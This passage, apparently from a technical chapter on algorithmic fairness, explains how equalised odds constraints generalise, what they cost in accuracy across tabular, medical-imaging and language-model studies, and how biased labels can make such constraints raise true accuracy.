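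Small samples also make fair models look unfair, because the gap is measured as an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction don't average out to zero. If both groups had a true TPR of 0.75 and 50 repayers each, the measured gap would average about seven percentage points. With 5,000 repayers each, it would average 0.7 points.

Woodworth and colleagues give a test that distinguishes a model with no violation from one with a violation of at least α. The lender measures the violation on n people and checks whether it exceeds α/2. In either case, the test gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ if

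n > 16 × log(32/δ) / (α² × share of people in the rarest combination)

In the lending example, the rarest combinations each contain 20% of applicants. For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the lender would need about 52,000 people, including about 10,000 in each of the rarest combinations. The guarantee holds for any distribution, but the usual normal approximation suggests about 1,000 people in each combination would be enough. In both calculations, halving α quadruples the number of people needed.

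### Choosing a model that looks fair by chance

A confidence interval for the gap is valid only if the lender measures the gap on data it did not use to choose the model. The training data does not meet this condition, because constrained training searches for a model with a small gap on that data, and some models have one by luck.

Suppose a lender has 50 past repayers in each of two groups and 20 candidate models, all with true TPRs of 0.80 for one group and 0.70 for the other. Each model has about a 14% chance of showing a gap below three points on this sample. If the models' chance errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will show a gap this small. A lender that picks such a model should expect a ten-point gap among its next applicants. With 5,000 repayers in each group, the chance that the lender would be misled this way is negligible.

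Training algorithms choose from far more than 20 models. They also tend to use all the slack, because a larger violation usually allows higher accuracy. The chosen model therefore tends to be at the limit on the training data, where a small sampling error is enough to put it over the limit on new data. A lender that wants a true violation of at most 0.10 should train with a slack below 0.10.

### A second correction on fresh data

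How badly a model can overfit the constraint depends on how flexible it is. Woodworth and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension d, the largest number of people whom the available models could sort into approvals and refusals in every possible way. For a linear rule it is one more than the number of features. Let m be the expected number of people in the rarest combination of label and group. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, training with a constraint gives

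violation ≤ slack + C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / m)

where C is a constant. This is an upper limit, so it does not prove that flexible models do overfit. They therefore also construct a case with a finite number of models, M, in which the trained model has at least an even chance of a true violation of

3 × log((M − 1)/5) / (4m)

or more. If m is 100, this is four points for a thousand models and nine points for a million. The result shows that overfitting can grow with the number of models, but not that it grows as fast as the upper limit allows. This minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and the upper limit only in proportion to 1/√m.

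Their remedy is to divide the data in two. The lender trains a model with the constraint on one half, then uses the other half to apply the correction that Hardt and colleagues designed for finished models. This second step sets only four probabilities, which leaves little room to fit chance patterns. The limit becomes

violation ≤ C × √(log(1/δ) / m)

with a different constant and no d. The amount of data required for a given violation now grows at the same rate as the amount that their test needs to detect one.

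Flexibility still affects accuracy, because the final model's error rate exceeds that of the best fair model of the same type by an amount that grows with d. The correction in the second step raises the error rate by no more than the size of the violation it removes, so removing a true violation of 0.05 lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points. The constraint in the first step limits this loss by leaving a smaller violation to correct.

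The lender can repeat the correction as new outcomes arrive, without retraining the model. The random decisions and the legal limits on using group membership remain drawbacks.

### Setting the prices on separate data

Woodworth and colleagues' second step works because a lender can always satisfy equalised odds by adjusting a few probabilities. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* extends the idea to constraints that can't always be satisfied this way. It again divides the data in two, but uses the second half to set the penalties for violations during training.

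Training is again a game between two players. One fits the model using only the first half of the data, and the other sets the penalties for violating the fairness constraints using only the second half. The second half therefore affects the model only through these penalties, and equalised odds for two groups needs just eight of them, however many parameters the model has. The paper proves a limit on the difference between the violation on the second half and the violation on new people, and this limit does not depend on how flexible the model is. Developers choose other training settings on separate data for the same reason.

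The proofs cover idealised algorithms, but the experiments used simpler ones that have no guarantee. The table compares fitting the model and setting the constraint penalties on separate data with the usual approach, which uses all the data for both. Each cell gives the largest constraint violation on the test data, followed by the test error rate.

| Data and constrained rate | No constraint | All data for both | Separate data |
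|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, acceptance rate | 0.075, 15.6% | 0.011, 15.6% | 0.005, 16.9% |
| COMPAS, TPR | 0.046, 35.3% | 0.038, 35.3% | 0.004, 37.8% |
| Crime in communities, FPR | 0.300, 14.2% | 0.022, 17.3% | None, 19.9% |
| Matching business listings, TPR and accuracy | 0.278, 15.6% | 0.073, 22.2% | 0.072, 22.1% |

Using separate data nearly eliminated the excess in the first three cases but raised the error rate by 1.3 to 2.6 points, probably in part because the model learns from half as many people. The COMPAS result is the clearest, since the usual approach hardly improved on having no constraint. The researchers deliberately used larger networks than the census and COMPAS data needed, to produce overfitting. In a test on artificial data, separate data also helped most with the largest network.

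Using separate data did not help with the business listings. That problem had 19 constraints, 16 of them for individual countries, and some countries had so few examples that splitting them in two left too few to set a reliable penalty for violating the constraint. None of the four experiments constrained TPR and FPR together, which equalised odds requires.

### A constraint that rested on 345 people

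A simple model can also fail to meet a fairness constraint on new data if a group is small. Cotter and colleagues trained a linear model on census data to predict high incomes, and required the TPR for black people, white people, women and men to be at least 95% of the overall TPR. Only 345 of the 34,189 people in the training data were black and had high incomes.

The experiments covered twelve versions of constrained training. For some of these, the table shows how far the worst group fell below the required minimum. A negative number means that every group was above the minimum.

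| Version | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Actual rates set the prices, mixture of at most five models | 0.018 | 0.056 |
| Actual rates set the prices, best single model | −0.002 | 0.015 |
| Surrogate sets the prices, mixture of at most five models | 0 | 0.003 |
| Surrogate sets the prices, mixture of all models | −0.041 | −0.044 |

The mixture in the second row greatly reduced the shortfall in training but did not reduce it on the test data. Cotter and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of black people with high incomes. Only four of the twelve versions met the limit on the test data, and they were the four that had met it by the widest margins in training, at least 0.017. This supports training with a tighter limit than the one the lender needs.

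The test data included only 179 black people with high incomes, so the TPR measured for them has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Every version was tested on the same 179 people, so comparisons between versions are more reliable than that margin suggests, though a different sample might still change how the versions rank.

Much larger data sets gave steadier results. Cotter and colleagues also trained models on 1.3 million examples from a Google search problem, with a limit on how often a new model could err on examples the old one got right. The excess over that limit never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points between training and test data.

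### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Large neural networks can learn every label in their training data. Such a network makes no errors on that data, so its equalised odds violation there is zero. A constraint on the training violation is then already satisfied, and a penalty adds nothing to the loss. The network will still make mistakes about new people, and nothing in its training prevents those mistakes from being more common in one group.

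Without any constraint, the COMPAS network exceeded the limit by only 0.4 points on the training data but by 4.6 points on the test data.

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, looked for the same problem in medical images. They trained a large network to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays, using about 179,000 images for training and 45,000 for validation. A further 234 images, labelled by radiologists, formed the test set. They compared the network's AUC for men and women, which measures how well its scores separate patients with a condition from those without it. The table gives the size of the gap in AUC, averaged over the five conditions.

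| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalised odds penalty on training data | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equalised odds penalty on validation data | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |

The test gap was nearly twice as large with the penalty on the training data as without it, and Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that such penalties can make a network less fair. But the validation gap, measured on almost 200 times as many images, was 0.007 in both cases. The test set is too small to show whether the penalty widened the gap. If about 30 men and 30 women in it had each condition and the true AUC was 0.80 for both sexes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.06. The results are better evidence that the penalty had no effect than that it did harm.

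The experiment also tests equalised odds only indirectly, because two groups can have the same AUC but different error rates at the threshold in use. The penalty as printed divides by everyone in a group instead of only those with the relevant label, so it targets equal error rates only if the condition is equally common in men and women.

Applying the penalty to validation data did not help either. Unlike using separate data to set the constraint multipliers, this trains the network's weights directly on the validation images, and a network with millions of weights can overfit those images too.

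The study's face recognition experiment used a larger test set, with 9,177 images of 1,000 people who did not appear in the training data. A penalty on the difference in average loss between men and women narrowed the accuracy gap in training, but on new people the gap stayed close to its size without the penalty. This is stronger evidence of overfitting, although it concerns accuracy rather than equalised odds. The improvement may instead have been confined to the final layer, which a face recognition system discards after training.

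### Larger margins for small groups

A network can classify all its training examples correctly and still place some of them close to the decision boundary, so similar people outside the training data may fall on the wrong side. Deng and colleagues' method, FIFA, therefore trains the network to keep examples from small groups further from the boundary. It subtracts a set amount from the score of the correct class before calculating the loss, so the network has to classify each example correctly by a wider margin.

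The margin is larger for the rarer label. It is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of examples, adjusted for group sizes, so a label with one sixteenth as many examples gets twice the margin. The developer can also add and tune an extra margin for the smaller group within each label. A model can fit the training data perfectly without having wide margins, so the margin requirement still affects training once a perfect fit satisfies the ordinary constraint. The finished model does not need group membership as an input.

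Deng and colleagues combined FIFA with the grid-search version of the reductions method. The network predicted whether a celebrity had blond hair, and the groups were men and women. The table gives the results at a tolerance of 0.01. They define the violation as the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps. The error rate is the average for the two labels, calculated here from their combined scores.

| | Training violation | Test violation | Test error |
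|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 6.7% | 20.3% | 7.7% |
| FIFA | 5.3% | 2.8% | 10.7% |

With FIFA, the test violation fell by more than 17 points, while the error rate rose by three. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Deng and colleagues chose the best settings for each method by its results on the test data, so those data were no longer held out, and FIFA had more settings to tune. FIFA's violation was also lower on the test data than in training, which suggests some luck. The advantage remained when Deng and colleagues repeated the training 20 times with the chosen settings, but they used the same test set each time.

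Simpler models had less of a problem even with the ordinary loss. A logistic regression trained on census data with that loss and the same tolerance had a violation of 6.8% on the training data and 6.7% on the test data.

### When the population changes

Held-out data usually come from the same population as the training data, but a lender that expands into another region, or keeps using a model for years, will meet different applicants. Equalised odds offers some protection if only the mix of groups changes.

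Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that a classifier satisfies equal opportunity exactly when its overall TPR stays the same whatever the mix of groups among people with a positive label. In the lending example, if Group 1 makes up a share π of all repayers,

overall TPR = 0.70 + 0.10 × π

This gives the original model's overall TPR of 0.76 when π is 0.6. If the lender moved to a region where Group 1 made up a fifth of repayers, the overall TPR would fall to 0.72. The coefficient of π is the TPR gap, so with no gap the overall TPR would not change with π. The same calculation among defaulters gives an overall FPR of 0.30 − 0.10 × π, where π is now Group 1's share of defaulters. Equalised odds therefore holds exactly when neither overall rate depends on the mix of groups within each label.

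The result assumes that repayers in each group have the same mix of features as before, and that defaulters do too. Each group's TPR and FPR then stay the same, so a ten-point gap does not change. If a recession made formerly reliable borrowers default, the features of both repayers and defaulters would change, and a model that had satisfied equalised odds might no longer do so.

Taturyan and colleagues also developed a training method that keeps the overall rate close to a chosen target across a range of group mixes. They trained models on census data from California and tested them in 11 other states. When the target was an acceptance rate, their method came closest to it in every state. The rate still varied somewhat, which is consistent with the states differing in more than racial mix.

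Even small changes in the data within groups can make a classifier less fair. Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, took a classifier whose acceptance rates on the COMPAS training data differed between groups by at most 0.02. When they reweighted the people in the data so that the distribution of each feature still looked almost the same, the gap rose to at least 0.2.

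Error rates can shift in the same way. Suppose two groups both have a TPR of 0.70, and no repayer's weight changes by more than 10%. Giving more weight to approved repayers in one group and to refused repayers in the other can move the TPRs to 0.73 and 0.67, a gap of six percentage points. Mandal and colleagues used an algorithm to find the most harmful weights, so their results show worst-case rather than typical failures of a constraint.

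They also trained classifiers to stay fair under many possible weightings. On most data sets, the fairness violation grew more slowly as the weights moved away from the original ones, for both equalised odds and demographic parity. Accuracy on the original test data fell by up to 5% to 10%. The violation on that data was about the same as with other fairness methods, except on COMPAS.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

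From 2021, Amsterdam tried to develop a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported on the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, consulted academics and welfare recipients, and audited the model extensively for bias.

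Amsterdam revised the model after testing revealed biased results. *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) reports that some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and that the city abandoned the system.

Several problems can make a fraud model's error rates differ between testing and use. Confirmed fraud may be so rare that each group has only a few cases. Current applicants may differ from past ones. Investigators also learn the truth only about the people they investigate. To separate these causes, a city would need to investigate a random sample of applicants, including people the model did not flag, that is large enough to contain the fraud cases needed to compare error rates between groups.

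## Measured accuracy costs

To measure how much equalised odds lowers accuracy on real data, researchers train many models and plot each one's held-out accuracy against its held-out violation. The models that no other model beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier, which shows the highest accuracy achieved at each level of violation. The accuracy lost at a slack of 0.05 is the difference between the frontier's highest accuracy and its accuracy at a violation of 0.05.

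The curve depends on which models the researchers trained and how well they trained them. After 2016, hundreds of papers proposed methods meant to improve on Hardt and colleagues' method for correcting a model after training, and many researchers came to assume that the newer methods were better. In 2023, Cruz and Hardt tested that assumption and identified two errors that had distorted earlier comparisons.

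### Two errors in comparing methods

One error is to compare methods at different levels of slack. In the lending example, correcting the model exactly gives an accuracy of 70%. Suppose a new training method reaches 72.5% with a violation of 0.05. It is 2.5 points more accurate than the exact correction, but no more accurate than correcting the original model with a slack of 0.05, which also gives 72.5%. The error was easy to make because training methods usually leave some violation, while the standard software for correcting a model was designed to leave none.

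The other error is to compare methods that start from different base models. Suppose the lender trains boosted trees with a constraint and gets 74% accuracy at a violation of 0.05, against 72.5% for the corrected original model. The gain may come from constraining the training, or boosted trees may be better at predicting repayment. If the same trees trained without a constraint were 78% accurate, and correcting them to a slack of 0.05 gave 75%, then constraining the training was the worse choice.

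### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt find out how much of a result comes from the base model by recovering an unconstrained classifier from the constrained model's scores. They call this unprocessing because it roughly reverses post-processing. The full comparison has five steps.

1. Take a model trained with a fairness method. Keep its scores and discard its decision threshold.
2. On validation data, choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, with no limit on the violation.
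3. Do the same for every other model, and pick the one with the highest accuracy.
4. Post-process the scores of that one model, choosing group thresholds again but now limiting the violation to a given slack.
5. On test data, compare the result with all the original models that have a similar violation.

After step 2, every model is unconstrained, so the models can be ranked by accuracy alone. Step 4 then sets the most accurate model to the same level of slack as its competitors.

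Unprocessing hardly changes a model that was trained without a constraint. If scores are calibrated in every group, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is the same for all groups:

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

The threshold is one half when both kinds of error count equally. Unprocessing changes constrained models much more than unconstrained ones. On census income data, it gave the constrained models similarly high accuracy and a similarly large fairness violation to the unconstrained models. This suggests that the constraint had mostly moved whole groups' scores up or down, which group thresholds can also do.

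### The 11,000-model comparison

Cruz and Hardt compared 20 ways of training a model. Four were gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression with no fairness method. Eight combined each of these algorithms with each of two methods that alter the data before training. The other eight constrained the training itself, using either version of the reductions method or FairGBM. Cruz and Hardt trained 50 models each way, with randomly chosen settings, which makes 1,000 models per test.

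Cruz and Hardt ran eleven tests on six data sets. Five came from the 2018 American Community Survey and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows each. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, changes of address and employment. They ran each of these five tasks with four racial groups and again with only white and Black people. The sixth data set was a survey of medical care use by 49,075 people, with three groups.

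In all eleven tests, the most accurate model, once post-processed, matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at every level of fairness violation, within the 95% confidence intervals. The reductions method and FairGBM came closest. The methods that altered the data lost much more accuracy for the same gain in fairness. Post-processing was also much faster. The linear program that sets the thresholds usually took a few seconds, while the reductions method took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary boosting.

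On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate scores came from boosted trees combined with a fairness method, not from an ordinary model. The result is therefore about how to meet the constraint once you have good scores, and a fairness method may still be one way to get them.

This fits Hardt and colleagues' theorem, because boosted trees probably produce nearly ideal scores on large tabular datasets. The failures that Woodworth and colleagues constructed did not appear in any of the tests.

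### Accuracy at stated levels of slack

On the income data, ACSIncome, the most accurate model had a violation of 0.38 with four groups and 0.16 with two. Two worked examples that the researchers released show how much accuracy is lost in reducing violations of this size. One is in Cruz and Hardt's conference slides, and the other is *Achieving equalized odds on real-world ACS data (ACSIncome)*, a notebook that accompanies their error-parity software and corrects a random forest with four racial groups.

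| | Violation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Slides, no constraint | 0.44 | 80.1% |
| Slides, slack of 0.05 | 0.05 | 79.9% |
| Slides, exact equalised odds | 0 | 77.6% |
| Notebook, no constraint | 0.355 | 80.2% |
| Notebook, slack of 0.05 | 0.081 | 79.9% |

In the slides, reducing the violation from 0.44 to 0.05 lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but removing the last 0.05 lowers it by another 2.3. Near zero violation, each 0.01 of slack raises accuracy by almost half a point, about as much as in the lending example. At larger violations, more slack adds almost nothing. Exact equality lowers accuracy this much because the group with the worst ROC curve limits all the others.

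The notebook's thresholds met the limit of 0.05 on the data used to set them, where the true positive rate was 0.70 for white and Asian people and 0.65 for Black people and everyone else. On new data, the violation was 0.081. The loss of 0.3 points therefore came with a violation of about 0.08, not 0.05.

These are single examples rather than averages. The loss can be smaller on other data simply because the unconstrained model already has a small violation. With only two groups, the most accurate model had a violation below 0.10 on four of the five census tasks, and below 0.01 on two. A slack of 0.05 causes no loss of accuracy on those two, and Cruz and Hardt discourage using them to test fairness methods.

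### Limits of the comparison

All six data sets are tables with a modest number of meaningful columns. Cruz and Hardt leave images and text, which are different, to later work. Small data sets may also be different. The confidence intervals were widest on the medical survey, where the scores may also have been further from ideal. The comparison could include only methods with usable public code, which are a small fraction of those in the literature.

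Group thresholds also require the decision-maker to know and use each person's group. Many of the competing methods do not, and American lenders are generally not allowed to set thresholds by race or sex. These lenders may therefore be unable to match the accuracy of the best group thresholds. Their loss of accuracy could still be larger or smaller than in these tests, because a model that ignores group membership is usually less accurate before any fairness constraint is applied.

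A model that doesn't see the sensitive attribute may still treat groups differently. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) compares threshold rules with a constrained training method on Adult, an older set of census income data. The threshold rules were clearly better at every point, although fairness was measured by the ratio of acceptance rates rather than by equalised odds. The constrained model never saw the sensitive attribute, but it had in effect learned to apply different thresholds to the two groups by using the other features.

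### Public programmes with a fixed budget

Some of the smallest reported losses of accuracy come from public services. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four programmes that can help only a limited number of people. Three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a crowdfunding site for schools.

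| Programme | Number selected | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 | 12% | Race |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| Help for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | 25% | Students old for their grade, and others |
| Help for crowdfunding appeals likely to fail | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

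Without a correction, the models were much better at finding people in need in some groups than in others. In the mental health programme, the TPR (recall, in the paper) was at least 40% higher for white people than for Black people, and in some periods twice as high. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group so that the TPRs matched and the total number selected stayed the same. They chose the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on the next.

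The correction brought the ratio between white and Black people close to one. Precision, the share of selected people who were in need, changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes. In a first test, which covered every model trained on the mental health data, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points.

More elaborate methods did no better. Choosing the best model for each group separately worked poorly for Hispanic people, who made up 11% of the population, probably because the choice overfitted a small sample. The 500 highest scorers from a model trained with Zafar and colleagues' constraint were as unequal as those from an unconstrained model, because the constraint applied at the model's own threshold and not at the cut-off for the top 500.

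These results don't show that full equalised odds can be achieved without losing accuracy, because only the TPR had to match and false positive rates could differ. The budget was also fixed, so each person added from one group replaces a person from another, and the loss depends on the difference between their chances of being in need. Suppose people near the cut-off have a 55% chance in one group and a 50% chance in the other. Replacing 50 of the 500 people selected, all from the first group, with people from the second then loses 2.5 correct selections on average, or half a percentage point of precision.

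In El Salvador, about 75,000 of 300,000 students would drop out, and roughly half of the 10,000 selected were among them, so the overall TPR was only about 0.07. At rates this low, one group's TPR could be twice another's with a gap of just a few percentage points, and closing that gap changes few selections.

Precision is a more sensitive measure than accuracy here. A one-point fall in precision would mean missing 100 more students who needed help and selecting 100 more who didn't. Those 200 mistakes would lower accuracy among all 300,000 students by only 0.07 points, so a study that reported accuracy instead could have missed a much larger loss of precision.

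Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that programmes with larger budgets would lose more precision, because they would reach further down the list, where fewer people are in need and thresholds must move further to close a gap. But when they varied the size of the mental health list, precision with and without the correction stayed almost identical.

### Tabular benchmarks since 2025

Recent tests on tabular data also report small accuracy losses, but few give accuracy at a stated slack. Boubekraoui and colleagues compared their extension of the reductions method with six other methods and concluded that it can improve fairness without reducing predictive performance. But their signed measure of equalised odds does not show how large a violation remained.

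Arévalo and Oliva reported small accuracy changes for their averaging method on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a set of old bank records. More than half of the average odds difference remained in every test. These figures are a poor guide to the accuracy lost under strict enforcement, because in the results in Cruz and Hardt's slides, most of the loss comes from removing the last of the disparity.

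Neither study contradicts the finding that thresholds on the most accurate model are hard to beat. Neither tests it at equal slack, either.

### Medical images

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on where error gaps in medical imaging come from. It examined 133 models that detect disease from X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. Two hospitals had recorded patients' race, and 117 chest X-ray models could be tested in each. No model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups within either hospital, but the false positive rate did in 107 models at the first hospital and 54 at the second. Among the models with significant differences, the median gap was 12 false positives per 100 healthy X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

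The groups with the lowest false positive rates also tended to have the lowest true positive rates. One would expect this if the groups had similar ROC curves but a shared threshold fell at a different point on each. Moving one group's threshold would then bring both of its rates closer to those of the other groups, unlike in the lending example. However, equal AUCs do not guarantee identical curves, and Lotfinia and colleagues did not test adjusting the thresholds. They suggest that hospitals look at thresholds before retraining a model.

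Most other work on medical images changes the training, and some of it takes for granted that this is better. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), for example, describes methods that act during training as generally superior and discusses only those in detail.

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, give the clearest figures for a training method. Their penalty looks for the group whose sick patients have the lowest scores and the group whose healthy patients have the highest, and pushes both sets of scores in the right direction. They tested it on 3,300 retinal scans and 82,282 chest X-rays, with groups defined by age, race and sex. Their measure of disparity is

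1 − ½ × (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR)

averaged over the three attributes. On the retinal scans, the penalty reduced it from 0.35 to 0.23 and lowered the AUC by 0.006. On the X-rays, it went from 0.25 to 0.13, and the AUC fell by 0.007. Five older methods left larger disparities on both data sets and lowered the AUC by between 0.008 and 0.061.

Those disparities are measured differently from the usual violations. The original lending model, with gaps of ten points in both rates, would score 0.23 on this measure, so the retinal model after the fairness intervention was about as unequal as the lending model before any intervention. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so moving a threshold leaves it unchanged. It therefore cannot show how many more wrong diagnoses a threshold correction would cause, and Kurian and colleagues did not include such a correction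 in their comparison.

In other tests the change in AUC was small and sometimes positive. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) compares eight fairness methods with ordinary training on medical data. In one comparison, ordinary training had an AUC of 84.1% and the fairness methods ranged from 82.2% to 84.8%. A small loss can mean that the method had little effect. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026), strengthening an equalised odds penalty on chest X-rays barely changed the AUC and barely improved fairness.

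Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested fairness methods on seven image data sets, including two of skin conditions. Most methods did not reliably beat carefully tuned ordinary training. Varying the training images, for instance by altering or combining them, helped more consistently. These results fit half of the tabular finding, that one should start from the best model available. The other half remains untested for equalised odds, because Tan and colleagues selected models by the accuracy gap between groups.

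### Language models used as classifiers

A language model can classify people from written descriptions of their cases. Developers often cannot retrain such a model or see its internal workings, which rules out most training methods. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) therefore use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers.

For income and race, the first question is whether a person's income is above $50,000. The next two are which race is likely if the income is high, and which if it is low. The answers give an estimated probability for each combination of race and income. After these estimates are adjusted to labelled data, they become the features of a small classifier trained with the reductions method or another fairness algorithm. The design is based on the theoretical result that the best fair classifier that cannot see a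 person's group depends only on these probabilities.

Xian and colleagues tested three fairness algorithms with four language models, including GPT-4o, on five data sets, three of them tabular. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between groups in any error rate, and varied how large a gap they allowed. Applying the algorithms to the language models' outputs gave more accurate classifiers at a given level of fairness than applying them to the models' internal representations or to the raw tables, especially when labelled data were scarce. This supports correcting a strong model's output, but it does not show that group thresholds beat every alternative, because the main tests assumed that nobody knows the person's group at the time of decision.

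*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) reports that, on tabular data, established fairness methods consistently did better than changing a language model's prompt or the examples in it. Tan and colleagues found that models combining vision and language had higher average accuracy than specialised image models but comparable gaps between groups, and that model size had little to do with the gaps.

### Why quoted costs vary

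Much of the variation in reported losses comes from the choice of measure. In the lending example, exact equalised odds lowers accuracy by 5 points and precision by 4.5 points. It also lowers profit by a fifth if a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. If the lender reported the AUC of its score, the loss would be zero. The loss of about 20% in the FICO study was also a loss of profit.

The amount of violation allowed, or slack, matters just as much. In Cruz and Hardt's slides, the same model loses 0.2 points of accuracy when the limit is 0.05 and 2.5 points when it is zero. If a study reports only a percentage reduction in disparity, readers can't tell whether its accuracy cost reflects a loose or a strict limit. More groups generally mean a larger violation to remove.

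A constraint's effect is measured against a base model, and Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights) and its learning rate changed both accuracy and fairness. A researcher who tunes a new method more carefully than the baseline can make the constraint appear to leave accuracy unchanged, or even improve it.

Some popular data sets are also unfit for measuring small differences. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because earlier work had found measurement bias in it and features that give away the outcome. They rejected German Credit because it has only 1,000 cases from 1973 to 1975, coded so that each person's sex can't be recovered. If a researcher holds out a fifth of those cases for testing, a single prediction changes accuracy by half a percentage point. Both data sets were still in use in 2026, including in Arévalo and Oliva's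 tests.

The first four results in the table, ending with the 2018 adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues, use accuracy and the largest gap in error rates. The remaining rows use other measures, so their figures can be compared only within each row.

| Result | Data and groups | Disparity before and after | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Hardt, slack of 0.05 | Example in slides | 0.44 to 0.05 | Accuracy −0.2 points |
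| Cruz and Hardt, exact | Example in slides | 0.44 to 0 | Accuracy −2.5 points |
| error-parity, slack of 0.05 | ACSIncome, four racial groups | 0.355 to 0.081 | Accuracy −0.3 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Adult, men and women | 0.083 to 0.011 | Accuracy −1.5 points |
| Rodolfa and colleagues | Mental health outreach, white and Black people | TPR ratio from 1.4–2.0 to about 1 | Precision changed by less than 1 point |
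| Kurian and colleagues | Retinal scans; age, race and sex | 0.35 to 0.23 (ratio measure) | AUC −0.006 |
| Kurian and colleagues | Chest X-rays; age, race and sex | 0.25 to 0.13 (ratio measure) | AUC −0.007 |

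## When enforcing the constraint raises accuracy

A constraint can never raise the best achievable accuracy if the recorded labels are correct. If the labels are wrong about one group, a classifier that repeats those errors scores higher when measured against them. A constraint that prevents this can lower measured accuracy while making decisions match the correct labels more often.

### A worked example

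Suppose an employer trains a classifier on the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all former employees. All took an entrance test, and their managers later rated them as competent or not. Half the men and half the women were in fact competent. The managers rated every man correctly but rated half the competent women as not competent.

| | People | Actually competent | Rated competent |
|---|---|---|---|
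| Men who passed the test | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Men who failed | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Women who passed the test | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Women who failed | 500 | 100 | 50 |

Managers gave a competent rating to only 40% of the women who passed. The rule that best matches the ratings therefore hires the men who pass and no women.

Hiring everyone who passes satisfies equal opportunity, even when the employer measures it on the faulty ratings. The TPR is 0.80 for both men (400 out of 500) and women (200 out of 250), because the managers overlooked competent women at the same rate whether they had passed or failed. Hiring nobody would also satisfy equal opportunity, but the employer would then be wrong about all 500 competent men.

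Equalised odds rules out hiring everyone who passes, because the 200 competent women who passed but got a bad rating count as false positives. The measured false positive rate is therefore 0.40 for women and 0.20 for men. The best rule that equalises true and false positive rates still hires every woman who passes, but hires a random 93% of the men who pass and 27% of the men who fail.

| Best rule on the ratings | Accuracy against the ratings | Accuracy against the truth |
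|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equalised odds | 67.5% | 75% |
| Equal opportunity | 72.5% | 80% |

Equal opportunity appears to lower accuracy by five points but actually raises it by 15. Equalised odds also raises accuracy, but by less, because it adds real mistakes about men to match predictions about women that count as mistakes only when compared with the ratings.

### The recovery theorem

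Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that this can happen under a range of biases. They assume that the data for Group A are accurate and that Group B's data are biased in up to three ways:

- Each person in Group B with a positive label stays in the data with probability β₁.
- Each person in Group B with a negative label stays in with probability β₀.
- Each remaining positive label in Group B changes to negative with probability ν.

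Let r be Group B's share of the population and η the error rate of the best possible classifier on unbiased data. The theorem requires

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × β₁ × (1 − 2ν) − η × β₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × β₀ − η × β₁ × (1 − 2ν)] > 0

If both inequalities hold, then of the classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data, the one with the fewest errors on that data is also the best classifier for the unbiased data. If the first inequality fails, rejecting everyone looks better on the biased data, and if the second fails, accepting everyone does.

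In the hiring example, r is 0.5, η is 0.2, ν is 0.5 and nobody is missing, so the left-hand sides of the two inequalities are 0.2 and 0.7. If women made up more than three quarters of the records, the first would be negative and the constrained employer would hire nobody, because the accurate data about men would no longer outweigh the faulty data about women. If Group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold no matter how severe the bias is, provided some correctly labelled positives remain.

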